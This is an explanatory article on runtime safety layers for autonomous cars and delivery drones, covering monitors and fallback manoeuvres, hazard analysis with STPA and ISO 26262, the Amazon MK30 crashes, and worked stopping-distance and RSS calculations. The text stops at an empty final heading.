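# Runtime safety intervention for autonomous cars and drones

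## How a runtime safety layer works

A runtime safety layer, also called runtime assurance, is a second control system that monitors an autonomous car or drone during operation ("runtime") and overrides it when a crash is seconds away. The idea is older than driverless cars. Some fighter jets have such a layer, as do all cars with automatic emergency braking.

In this invented example, a robotaxi is travelling at 11 metres per second (about 25 miles an hour) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The car has components that Zoox (2026), a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, describes in its published safety case framework. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) send their readings to the main driving software. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects, prediction software estimates where each object will go, and the planner chooses a trajectory,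 which is a path with a speed at every point along it. If the perception software misclassifies the pedestrian as roadside clutter, the planner has no pedestrian to avoid and chooses a trajectory that runs through her.

The sensor readings also go to a separate collision checker, which has its own perception software. It searches the strip of road the planned trajectory will cover, finds a solid object there, calculates that the car will hit it, and rejects the trajectory. A braking command goes out instead, and an electronic control unit applies the brakes. In an earlier safety report, Zoox (2021) described two such units, each able to manage the braking system alone, so the override still works if one fails. A separately controlled parking brake serves as a further backup.

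All of this is the company's own account of its design. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), the framework reflects Zoox's methodology and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case of a safety system overriding a pilot's controls. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As his instructor shouted a third order over the radio to recover, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

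The jet and the robotaxi share one architecture. The *primary controller* normally operates the vehicle. In the jet it is the student pilot, and in the robotaxi it is the learned driving software. The *monitor* checks whether the vehicle is about to become unsafe. When it raises an alarm, the *backup controller*, which is simpler and better verified, takes over and carries out a *fallback manoeuvre*, which is always the same roll and pull-up for the F-16 and a stop for the robotaxi.

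Hobbs and colleagues write the whole layer as a function. It takes in the vehicle's state *x* (position, speed and so on) and the command that the primary controller wants, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and it puts out the command that the vehicle actually obeys, *u*<sub>act</sub>. Keeping *x* within the safety limits comes first. Subject to that, *u*<sub>act</sub> should stay as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as possible. In the classic version, the Simplex architecture, the layer repeats a short loop:

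1. Take the primary controller's command and predict the vehicle's state one step later.
2. Check whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
3. If it could, pass the command through untouched. If it could not, send the backup controller's command.

The states that pass the check make up the safe set; past the point of no return, no command of any kind prevents the crash. (Some layers filter the command, changing it slightly, where Simplex switches controllers outright.)

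A runtime safety layer in a car can help only if it can apply the brakes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official US report on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. According to *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the investigators' findings, the car's software had computed a need to brake, but Uber had deliberately blocked that command from reaching the brakes. By the commentary's estimate, even a warning to the safety driver 1.3 seconds before impact would have made the collision much slower and possibly survivable.

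### Why engineers can verify the checker

Verification means showing that a system meets its requirements, which is hard for a learned driving controller. The controller is a neural network, a very large set of numbers tuned by training on examples. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, so there is no complete requirement to check the controller against, and there are far too many possible images to try them all. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers have proved some neural network controllers safe, but that these systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee.

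The checker has a much narrower job. For a car that stops in a straight line, the rule can fit on one line. The distance *d* to the obstacle must satisfy

*d* > *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes bite and *a* the deceleration. At 11 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres. School mechanics proves the rule for every speed and distance at once, and an engineer can read through the few lines of code that apply it.

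Because the checker's rule does not refer to how the planner works, verification gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain the planner. Hobbs and colleagues also discuss how to check the checker, since a third system to monitor it would need a fourth, and so on. Advocates of Simplex respond by keeping the switching logic and the backup manoeuvre simple enough to verify directly.

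But the proof covers only the rule, not the accuracy of the numbers that go into it. On ice the same car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and would then need more than 33 metres. A checker that still uses 7 will brake far too late.

The distance *d* is harder still, because software has to find the obstacle first. *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, a Zoox job advertisement for the collision avoidance team, describes a combination of geometric algorithms and deep learning. Part of that checker is therefore a learned system, which is hard to verify for the same reasons as the software it checks, though its task is smaller. "Small and verified" is a fair description of a good checker's decision rule, but it is much less certain that it describes the perception that feeds the rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the related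 point that a monitor can detect a broken safety condition only if the rest of the system exposes the relevant information to it.

### Planning, testing and airbags

An ordinary planner also avoids collisions, but it has to balance safety against progress, comfort and traffic law, and it shapes the drive long before anything goes wrong. The safety layer deals only with safety and acts late. A car that relied on the layer alone would drive in the way Koopman criticises in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He objects to a robotaxi that drives obliviously at the speed limit and brakes hard only once a collision is imminent, and he wants robotaxis compared with a careful human who slows down when a situation looks risky. The layer therefore needs a planner that slows the car early in such situations.

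The layer also checks for a limited range of problems. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier filters have mostly checked for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for manoeuvres the vehicle cannot perform. A command can pass all of those checks and still leave the vehicle unable to finish its trip.

Testing before release samples situations that engineers have thought of or recorded, whereas a runtime layer deals with the situation that has actually arisen, whether or not anyone tested it. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues test Waymo's robotaxi software in conflicts that other road users start and that demand an urgent evasive manoeuvre. They describe the number of possible scenarios as potentially infinite. Aviation shows how far testing alone can fall short.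 The standard for the worst failures in commercial aircraft is a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

Airbags and seat belts protect riders when the runtime safety layer has failed to prevent a crash. Zoox sorts its safety measures under "Prevent" and "Protect", and the runtime layer belongs under "Prevent". The distinction matters most for pedestrians, because a rider's airbag doesn't protect them.

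### Who watches the road, and who acts

How much a car relies on the safety layer depends on what the human inside still has to do. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, defines the usual scale. It has six levels, and two questions explain most of the differences between them.

| Level | What the automation does | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails |
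|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on a sustained basis | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | System | A person who must be ready to take over |
| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | System | System |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, although SAE International reserves that name for Level 1. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system. At Level 3, the person can stop watching the road but must still respond when the car requests it or when there is an obvious fault, such as a broken suspension. At Level 4, nobody has to respond, so the system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself.

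An SAE level describes the role that a car's design gives a person, regardless of what the person does in practice, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it steps in only for a moment and never takes over the driving, so a car at any level can have it. In a Level 3, 4 or 5 car, SAE International considers collision avoidance part of the automated driving system.

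The "limited conditions" in the table are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the makers designed the system for. One of SAE International's examples is a feature that drives only in slow, stop-and-go motorway traffic. Level 3 and 4 features have to detect when they reach the edge of their domain, so fog can trigger a fallback even when no part has broken and the road ahead is empty.

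Some driverless cars also have people in a control room. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance, while a remote assistant only advises. Zoox employs remote assistants, who may approve or suggest a different route, but the robotaxi stays responsible for every driving decision. A remote assistant therefore could not brake for the pedestrian in the opening example.

### How a multirotor flies, and flight out of sight

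The most common civil drone is the multirotor, which flies on several upward-facing propellers, usually four, each with its own electric motor. The drone hovers when the combined thrust equals its weight. A 2-kilogram drone weighs about 20 newtons, so each of four propellers supplies about 5 newtons. Speeding up all four makes the drone climb. Speeding up the rear pair tips the nose down, so part of the thrust pulls the drone forward. Two propellers spin clockwise and two anticlockwise so that their twisting effects cancel. Running the clockwise pair faster or slower than the anticlockwise pair turns the drone on the spot.

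A multirotor drone does not level itself, so a flight computer reads motion sensors hundreds of times a second and corrects the motor speeds, even when a person is flying it. The drone has no wings, so it cannot glide if it loses thrust. From 120 metres, it would hit the ground in about five seconds, ignoring air resistance.

A drone cannot simply stop as a fallback, as a robotaxi can. Hobbs and colleagues group cars with vertical take-off aircraft as vehicles that can come to rest in a safe place, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle. But a multirotor at rest in the air is hovering, which drains the battery, so this is only a temporary measure before landing. The same paper describes an architecture for unmanned aircraft with a safety layer at each level of control. The innermost layer keeps the aircraft stable, and others check the guidance commands, the waypoints and the mission's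 tasks.

In the simplest kind of drone operation, the operator keeps the drone in view and steers it clear of people and other aircraft. Parcel delivery and pipeline inspection depend on flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the operator works from a screen. A radio link carries commands to the drone and sends back its position, battery level and perhaps video. BVLOS flight therefore needs a way to detect other aircraft, such as helicopters, without relying on the operator's eyes, and a plan for what the drone does when the link drops. The monitor and backup controller that handle a lost link must be on board, because a safety layer on the ground would lose contact with the drone when the operator did.

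### What the layer does not excuse

A safety layer can introduce new hazards. Hobbs and colleagues list added cost and complexity, more components that can fail and more openings for a cyberattack, and they advise against a layer wherever a simple, fully verified controller would do the job. An intervention can also cause an accident. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Zoox filed a recall in March 2025 because its software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard", which raises the risk of a rear-end collision. The recall concerned the driving software in general and does not single out the collision checker, but any checker that can apply the brakes can make the same mistake.

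The more important limit is that the vehicle's safety still depends on the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system's safety, but that it is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller. Suppose the primary controller creates a deadly situation once in 1,000 hours and the layer misses one in 100 of them. The vehicle then crashes once in 100,000 hours. If the primary controller were ten times worse, the vehicle would crash once in 10,000 hours with the same layer.

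Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats the two failures as independent. The robotaxi's planner and its checker use the same sensors, so fog that prevents one from detecting the pedestrian may well prevent the other from detecting her too.

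## Identifying failures that cannot be undone

The designers of a safety layer have to decide which failures it must catch, and the most urgent are the irreversible ones. A failure is irreversible when no action still available can prevent serious harm or restore control. For example, if a robotaxi's main brake unit fails, the fault is serious but reversible as long as a second unit can still stop the car in the distance left. The same fault is irreversible if the car has no second unit or the second unit takes over too late.

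### Four kinds of irreversible failure

The most familiar kind of irreversible failure occurs when a vehicle can no longer stop in time, which can happen even if nothing is broken. A car with perfect brakes that needs 12 metres to stop will hit a pedestrian 10 metres ahead unless it can steer around them.

A vehicle that loses its means of control may also be unable to maneuver, even with plenty of room. DroneXL (2022) describes an 89-pound Amazon MK27 delivery drone that fell "in an uncontrolled state" after a propeller failed. According to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023), a later version of the MK27 lost all power because its operator had installed a battery without enough charge.

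Injury and death cannot be undone, and they are the main reason other kinds of irreversible failure matter. If a drone loses power over an empty field, its owner loses the drone, but the same failure over a playground could kill a child. The analysis therefore has to cover the people near the vehicle as well as possible failures inside it.

Some interventions cannot be undone, even when they turn out to be mistakes. A car's computer can release the brakes after a false alarm, although a lorry may already have hit the car from behind. A multirotor that cuts its motors in the air starts to fall at once, and a drone that has opened a parachute cannot repack it.

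AAIB (2025), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a drone that crashed in woodland while approaching a landing site beside Coventry Hospital. The flight had a second pilot as a safety backup. Because of a software bug and a loss of synchronisation between the two pilots, the second pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm" when the drone took off. When the drone came within range of this backup controller, its motors lost power and it crashed.

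### How speed and height change the outcome

Suppose a perception fault hides a pedestrian from a car's software until she is 20 metres away. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier example, a car travelling at 11 metres per second stops with about 8 metres to spare. At 20 metres per second, or 45 miles an hour, the car needs about 35 metres to stop and hits her at about 14 metres per second, which is probably fatal. The harm caused by the same fault therefore depends on the car's speed. Even in the faster car, braking removes about half the energy of the impact, so a safety layer should keep acting when it can no longer prevent the collision.

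Just as distance gives a car room, height can give a drone's crew time to try repairs and influence where the aircraft comes down, even when they cannot bring it home. The US accident investigation agency, NTSB (2025), describes a fixed-wing drone that lost all engine power over open water at 5,500 feet, near the end of a 72-hour flight in Alaska. The crew tried to fix the problem and glided towards shore, and the drone came down on a beachside cliff. In an accident that the US Air Force investigated, a military drone's engine lost its torque within one second at cruising altitude. The crew worked through checklists for about 16 minutes, then shut the engine down and made a forced landing in the water, nearly 23 minutes after the failure.

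Height helps a multirotor only if something on board can act during the fall. Suppose the motors stop at 60 metres and later restart with thrust equal to twice the drone's weight. The drone then slows down at the same rate at which it sped up, so it needs as much height to stop as it has already lost. If the motors restart after one second, the drone has fallen 5 metres and needs another 5. After about 2.5 seconds, it has fallen 30 metres and needs all of the remaining 30. From a height of 6 metres, the deadline would be about 0.8 seconds. (These figures ignore air resistance and tumbling, both of which matter in practice.)

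Cutting the motors becomes less dangerous again very close to the ground, because the drone has little distance to fall. Once the drone has landed, it should cut them. Since the command is the same at 60 metres and on the landing pad, engineers have to judge it together with the drone's height.

### Working through the hazards in order

Engineers look for these failures before release with a hazard analysis, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson explains that STPA covers both component failures and accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". An engineer who listed only the parts that might break would have missed the undercharged battery, for example, since the operator reported no mechanical failure before that crash.

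Thomas (2020), who wrote the handbook with Leveson, sets out four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis by listing losses and hazards. A guide from Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, reproduces the handbook's sample losses, which run from death or injury to lost customer satisfaction. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, such as a drone in the air without thrust.
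2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends each command and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning the commands that would create a hazard in some situation.
4. Find the loss scenarios, meaning the reasons why a controller might send such a command, or why a correct command might have no effect.

For the third step, Thomas (2013) lists four ways a command can be hazardous. It can be missing when safety requires it, present when it is unsafe, too early or too late, or wrong in duration. For a car's brakes, examples of the four are failing to brake for a pedestrian, braking hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind, braking too late, and releasing the brakes before the car has stopped. For a drone's motor-cut command, examples include leaving the propellers spinning after landing while someone walks up, cutting the motors in mid-flight,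 and cutting them just before touchdown.

Thomas (2024) illustrates the fourth step with a spacecraft lander. The landing legs vibrate as they unfold, which produces a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The signal corrupts the computer's process model, its stored picture of the vehicle's state. The computer then wrongly records the lander as being on the ground and disables the thrusters, and the lander crashes. NASA's investigators considered this the most probable cause of the loss of Mars Polar Lander in December 1999.

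STPA finds hazards but does not rank them. Carmakers do that with ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers give each hazard three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E3 means roughly 1 to 10 per cent of operating time, and E4 means more than that.
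- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes whether the driver or other people involved could avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than 90 per cent of them could.

The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, which sets how rigorous development must be. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Hazards with lower totals, or with a zero in any rating, need none of these levels.

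The last step is to ask whether any action is still possible after the fault, and for how long. The table shows the whole process for two invented hazards. ISO 26262 does not cover drones, so the drone's ratings use its scales but are not ratings under the standard.

| Step | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Robotaxi at 11 metres per second, pedestrian 20 metres ahead | Delivery drone 60 metres above a suburb |
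| Unsafe control action | No braking for the pedestrian | Motors cut in the air |
| Loss scenario | The main brake unit fails and does not carry out the command | A false altitude reading registers as a landing |
| Severity | S3: the impact could kill | S3: the falling drone could kill |
| Exposure | E4: pedestrians are nearby for more than 10% of driving time | E3: people are underneath for 1 to 10% of flying time |
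| Controllability | C3: nobody on board can brake | C3: a person below has about 3.5 seconds to notice and move |
| Rating | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, level D | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, level C |
| Does any action remain? | Yes: a second brake unit can stop the car if it takes over within about 0.7 seconds | Only a motor restart within about 2.5 seconds, or a parachute if the drone has one |
| What the design needs | A second brake unit that meets the deadline | Independent proof of landing before any motor cut |

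The drone gets the lower rating because its exposure is lower, even though there are far fewer ways to recover from its fault. People are underneath the drone less often than they are near the car. This is a sensible way to rank hazards by risk, but an engineer can't tell from the rating where a backup would help and where the only good option is to prevent the command.

Controllability does not answer the last question for a robotaxi, because it concerns what people can do and a robotaxi has no driver. If an attentive driver could press the brake pedal, the car hazard might get C2 and drop to level C. Without a driver, the engineer has to list separately what the car itself can still do. ISO 26262 includes a related quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the dangerous event it could cause if no safety mechanism steps in.

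### The Amazon crashes of December 2024

The drone hazard in the table is close to a real case, the crashes of Amazon's MK30. This drone, the successor to the MK27, has six propellers, takes off vertically and then cruises like a plane. The fullest account of the crashes is a Bloomberg report, published in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone dropped a package at a dummy house on the company's test range in Oregon, then flew back to land on an asphalt pad. During the descent, its software cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres), and the drone fell and smashed. Four minutes later, a second MK30 lost power in the same way at 183 feet (56 metres) and crashed. Without air resistance, each fall would have taken between three and four seconds. The NTSB's record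 lists no injuries.

The MK30 measured its height with lidar. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers. A recent software update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the drones, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power.

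Accounts disagree about the role of rain. Bloomberg reports that both drones flew through light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The copied record lists the weather as suitable for visual flight, but this depends on visibility and cloud and does not rule out a light shower. The accounts agree on the update, the false altitude and the loss of power, which are enough to support the lesson for designers.

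Other conditions can also disturb the height measurement. In a post about its drones, Amazon said that dust in Phoenix could sometimes interfere with an altitude sensor and, in "extremely rare cases", could have caused an inaccurate reading, though it said this had never led to a safety issue. An engineer who tried to list every kind of weather that might cause a false lidar reading would probably miss something. STPA starts from the command, so the analyst asks what would prevent a motor cut in the air, whatever caused the false reading.

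The older MK27 had a partial safeguard: two metal prongs on its underside, called squat switches, that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The reason is unclear, though Bloomberg suggests cost, weight and a change in delivery method. Amazon had meant the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet.

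Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that a backup sensor of this kind might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors, and that the design met the requirements of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

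The voting rule as described would have blocked these shutdowns, because two unpressed switches would have outvoted the lidar's "landed" reading. As Amazon points out, nobody has rerun the flights with switches fitted, and the critics are anonymous. Amazon's remedy follows the same principle. Kudrna said the company now used several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading could not cause an accident. She declined to describe how the inputs work, so outsiders cannot judge how independent they are.

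Amazon paused its commercial drone deliveries on 17 January 2025 to change the software. It told Chain Store Age (2025) that the December crashes were not the "primary reason". The FAA approved the changes on 12 March, and commercial flights resumed in April.

The second crash also points to a problem with fleets. An update can put the same fault into every vehicle, so an unexplained motor cut in one is evidence about all of them. Grounding the other drones for an hour does little harm and can be reversed. In October 2025, according to FLYING, two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was still investigating the first impact. A rule that paused nearby flights after an unexplained loss might have saved the second drone in both cases, if it took effect within minutes.

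### Confirming an action that cannot be withdrawn

The MK30 case supports the general design rule that an irreversible action needs stronger and more independent confirmation than a reversible one. Cutting the motors before the drone has landed may destroy it and kill someone underneath, while waiting two seconds too long after a landing only keeps the propellers spinning for two more seconds. A single doubtful reading can justify slowing down or holding a hover, because the software can reverse either decision a moment later.

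Independence between sensors matters more than their number. If two lidars run the same faulty update, both may falsely indicate a landing at once, so the second can't be relied on to catch the error. A squat switch helps because it detects landing by contact, so neither rain nor a lidar update affects it.

By the rough calculation above, restarting the motors within about 2.6 seconds could save a drone falling from 66 metres, if it had enough spare thrust. But the false reading in an MK30-style failure can also prevent this recovery, because software that has recorded a landing will not try to restart the motors. Any recovery function therefore needs its own evidence that the drone is falling, such as an accelerometer reading, which is close to zero in free fall.

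Before the software cuts the motors, the accelerometer cannot show whether the drone has landed, because it gives the same reading in a steady hover as on the ground. A designer can make the first step reversible by having the software reduce thrust by a tenth and wait half a second. A drone on the ground stays where it is, while a hovering drone sinks about 12 centimetres and its accelerometer reads a tenth low. If the software detects that low reading, it restores full thrust and rejects the landing signal.

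Extra confirmation can also block an action that the vehicle needs. If a drone required both squat switches to close, one jammed switch would leave the propellers spinning beside a customer. The MK27's two-out-of-three vote tolerates one wrong sensor, whether it falsely reports that the drone is on the ground or in the air. The problem in the Coventry crash is harder to solve, because a safety pilot may have good reason to cut the motors in flight, for instance if the drone is heading for a crowd. The software therefore cannot refuse every in-flight cut. A separate command that the pilot must deliberately hold down would still allow such a cut, but would prevent a forgotten switch setting from triggering one.

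A parachute allows the least time for checking, since it needs height to open and the drone loses height during every check. The designer has to ensure that the system confirms the failure while the drone is still high enough for the parachute to work.

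## Calculating the last moment to intervene

Every confirmation check takes time, so the designer has to calculate how much is available. This requires locating the point of no return and setting the alarm early enough for the fallback manoeuvre to finish before the vehicle reaches it. School mechanics is enough to calculate this for a car heading towards a wall, but in traffic the answer also depends on what other drivers might do.

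### When the crash is already certain

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but it will in about 14 milliseconds, and it would need more than 140 metres to stop on a dry road.

Hobbs and colleagues express each safety limit as a function φ(*x*) of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive as long as the vehicle respects the limit. For the wall, φ is the car's distance from it. The *constraint set* contains every state in which all these functions are zero or positive, so the car two feet from the wall is still in it.

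The *safe set* is a part of the constraint set that the vehicle never leaves once inside, a property called forward invariance. It depends on the controller as well as the vehicle, since a controller that brakes gently has a smaller safe set than one that brakes hard. A set is *control invariant* if at least one controller could keep the vehicle inside it forever within the limits of the brakes and motors. The largest control invariant set within the constraint set is the *viability kernel*, and once the vehicle crosses its edge, no controller can keep it within the constraint set forever.

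A car driving straight at a wall is in the kernel as long as *v*² ≤ 2*aD*, where *v* is its speed, *a* is the deceleration it can achieve by braking and *D* is its distance from the wall. With braking at 7 metres per second squared and no delay, a car moving at 2.9 metres per second (6.5 miles an hour) can stop in two feet.

Robotics has an older name for the states outside the kernel, inevitable collision states. The paper *Inevitable collision states* defines one as a state from which the robot eventually collides with an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. At low speed, these states barely extend beyond the obstacle itself, but *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a planning textbook, points out that the region grows dramatically with speed. By the formula above, doubling the speed makes the region four times as deep.

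Moving obstacles make the region much harder to calculate. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations are either too conservative or fail to give a proper guarantee. Even a correct answer may be of little use in a crowd. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* found that the set of inevitable collision states is often so large that the robot has to stop and wait too often. The paper instead estimates the probability of a collision, and allows for people moving out of the robot's way. Other roboticists accept a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. That is reasonable for a slow indoor robot, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger.

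### What a late alarm costs

The stopping-distance rule from the robotaxi example, *d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*), adds the distance covered during the delay *τ* to the braking distance. The braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*) because the car takes *v*/*a* seconds to slow from *v* to zero, at an average speed of *v*/2.

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 38.6 metres to stop. It covers 10 metres before it starts to slow and 28.6 metres while braking.

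If an obstacle is 38.6 metres ahead and the alarm comes one second late, the car covers 30 metres before the brakes engage, which leaves 8.6 metres for braking. Braking over a distance *s* reduces the square of the speed by 2*as*, in this case from 400 to 280. The car hits the obstacle at about 16.7 metres per second, with 70 per cent of its original kinetic energy.

The same algebra gives an impact speed of √(2*av*Δ) for any lateness Δ, as long as the car has some room left to brake.

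| Alarm late by | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 5.3 m/s |
| 0.25 seconds | 8.4 m/s |
| 0.5 seconds | 11.8 m/s |
| 1 second | 16.7 m/s |

The first tenth of a second of delay matters far more than any later one. A monitor that runs ten times a second can detect the boundary up to a tenth of a second late. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle travels 2 metres in that time, so the designer should add 2 metres to the threshold to allow for this delay alone.

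### A safe gap behind another car

Unlike a wall, a car in front keeps moving while it brakes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the self-driving technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for such cases.

A car boxed in by other cars on a motorway cannot stop a neighbour from swerving into it, so no controller can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is instead designed to guarantee that the car will never cause one. It expresses five rules of careful driving mathematically: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is blocked, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

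The rule for following another car in the same lane gives a minimum gap:

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*a*<sub>max</sub>*ρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*<sub>max</sub>*ρ*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The rear car's speed is *v*<sub>r</sub> and the front car's is *v*<sub>f</sub>. The response time *ρ* plays the same part as the delay *τ*. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes a sample set of values: a response time of 0.3 seconds, a maximum acceleration *a*<sub>max</sub> of 2 metres per second squared, braking *b*<sub>min</sub> of 4 for the rear car, and braking *b*<sub>max</sub> of 8 for the front car. With both cars at 20 metres per second, the terms are:

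| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* | Distance the rear car covers during its response time | 6.0 m |
| ½*a*<sub>max</sub>*ρ*² | Extra distance if it happens to be accelerating at the time | 0.1 m |
| (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*<sub>max</sub>*ρ*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) | Its braking distance, from a speed that has risen to 20.6 m/s | 53.0 m |
| −*v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>) | The front car's braking distance, which adds to the room available | −25.0 m |
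| *d*<sub>min</sub> | Minimum gap | 34.1 m |

This is a gap of about 1.7 seconds, mostly because the calculation assumes that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both braked at 8 m/s², a gap of less than 8 metres would be enough.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has to make what RSS calls the proper response. For up to *ρ* seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*<sub>max</sub>. It must then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front. For cars in different lanes, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation is dangerous only when the gaps along the road and across it are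 both too small, so a car driving alongside in the next lane does not trigger braking.

An RSS alarm usually comes well before the point of no return. In the example, the front car stops 25 metres further on, so the rear car has 59 metres in which to stop. It needs all 59 if it brakes at 4 m/s², but only 36 at 7 m/s². The reserve depends on how the designer reads *b*<sub>min</sub>. Hasuo describes it as the hardest comfortable braking. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes it as the least braking that the rear car can deliver in a panic stop. A designer who takes the second reading and sets *b*<sub>min</sub> to 7 m/s² gets a minimum gap of 11 metres, which leaves no reserve if the brakes underperform.

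### Agreeing on what other drivers might do

The proof for the car-following rule assumes that the front car brakes no harder than *b*<sub>max</sub> and doesn't reverse. Hasuo also excludes the case where a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly. A designer could allow for harder braking by setting *b*<sub>max</sub> very high, but the rear car would then have to treat every moving car as if it were stationary. In the example, the gap would grow to 59 metres, and other drivers would keep pulling into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set *b*<sub>max</sub> because the choice trades safety against traffic flow.

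IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering body IEEE published in April 2022, covers the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For several common scenarios, the standard lists the quantities for which a developer has to assume a limit. When a vehicle is following another, these include how hard the one in front can brake. At a pedestrian crossing, they include how fast a person can move and how quickly they can change direction.

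These limits appear in the overview only as symbols, but their values matter a great deal. The working group's literature review found a maximum walking speed of 1.8 metres per second in one study and 4.6 for jaywalkers at a junction in another. A pedestrian standing 3 metres from the car's path would reach it in 1.7 seconds at the lower speed and 0.65 seconds at the higher one. Other studies recorded a runner at 12.4 metres per second, about as fast as the world's best sprinters. A car that allowed for that speed would have to pass every pavement very slowly.

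According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's web page, a separate guide (IEEE 3321-2024) covers how to find suitable values. The page also lists errors in perception and prediction as outside the scope of IEEE 2846 and includes a warning that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE has since approved an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025.

Some regulators had already chosen values for this calculation. The overview cites a German rule that lets designers assume the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Using 10 instead of 8 increases the gap in the worked example from 34 to 39 metres.

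### Is RSS too cautious, or not cautious enough?

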